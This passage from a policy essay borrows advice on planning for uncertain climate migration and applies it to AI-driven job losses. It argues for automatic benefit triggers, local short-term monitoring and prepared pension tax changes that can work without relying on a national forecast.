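Migration researchers have faced the objection that such ranges are too wide to guide policy. The Center for Global Development's *We Can't Predict How Many People Will Move Because of Climate Change* argues that large-scale models are "currently not worth much" as predictions, and advises governments to plan anyway. It recommends that officials weigh the costs and benefits of each measure in several scenarios and prefer those that work well in most of them. It also recommends that they rely on short-term, local projections, which tend to be more accurate, and fund several for the same place so that they can compare them. It advises against citing predictions of mass migration, even to win support for aid.

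One argument for short forecast horizons comes from a study of China. Before 2000, unusual temperatures led more people to move away permanently, but after 2000 the effect reversed, probably because fewer households depended on the harvest. A model based on the earlier years would have predicted the later effect in the wrong direction. Estimates of how employers respond to AI could go out of date in the same way, and sooner.

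For jobs, this means choosing measures whose cost grows with the number of jobs lost. Suppose a state automatically lengthens unemployment benefits whenever its unemployment rate passes 6%. The rule may never take effect if AI eliminates 0.4 million jobs nationwide, but if AI eliminates 14 million, workers start getting longer benefits even if nobody predicted the losses. People can support such measures without agreeing on the forecast. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 62% of economists supported longer and more generous benefits for workers displaced by automation, although their median forecast was that these benefits would change neither growth nor participation.

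The local advice also works well for AI job losses. A town with one large call center can ask the owner about plans for the next two years, check vacancies every month and reserve places at the nearest college, all without a national total.

Some decisions, however, depend on the size of the number. A government that pays for pensions mainly through taxes on wages has to decide years ahead whether to tax something else, and the right answer is different for 0.4 million lost jobs than for 14 million. Automatic rules can't remove that problem, so the best the government can do is prepare the tax change, decide which published figure would trigger it, and pay for research on the input that makes the range so wide.
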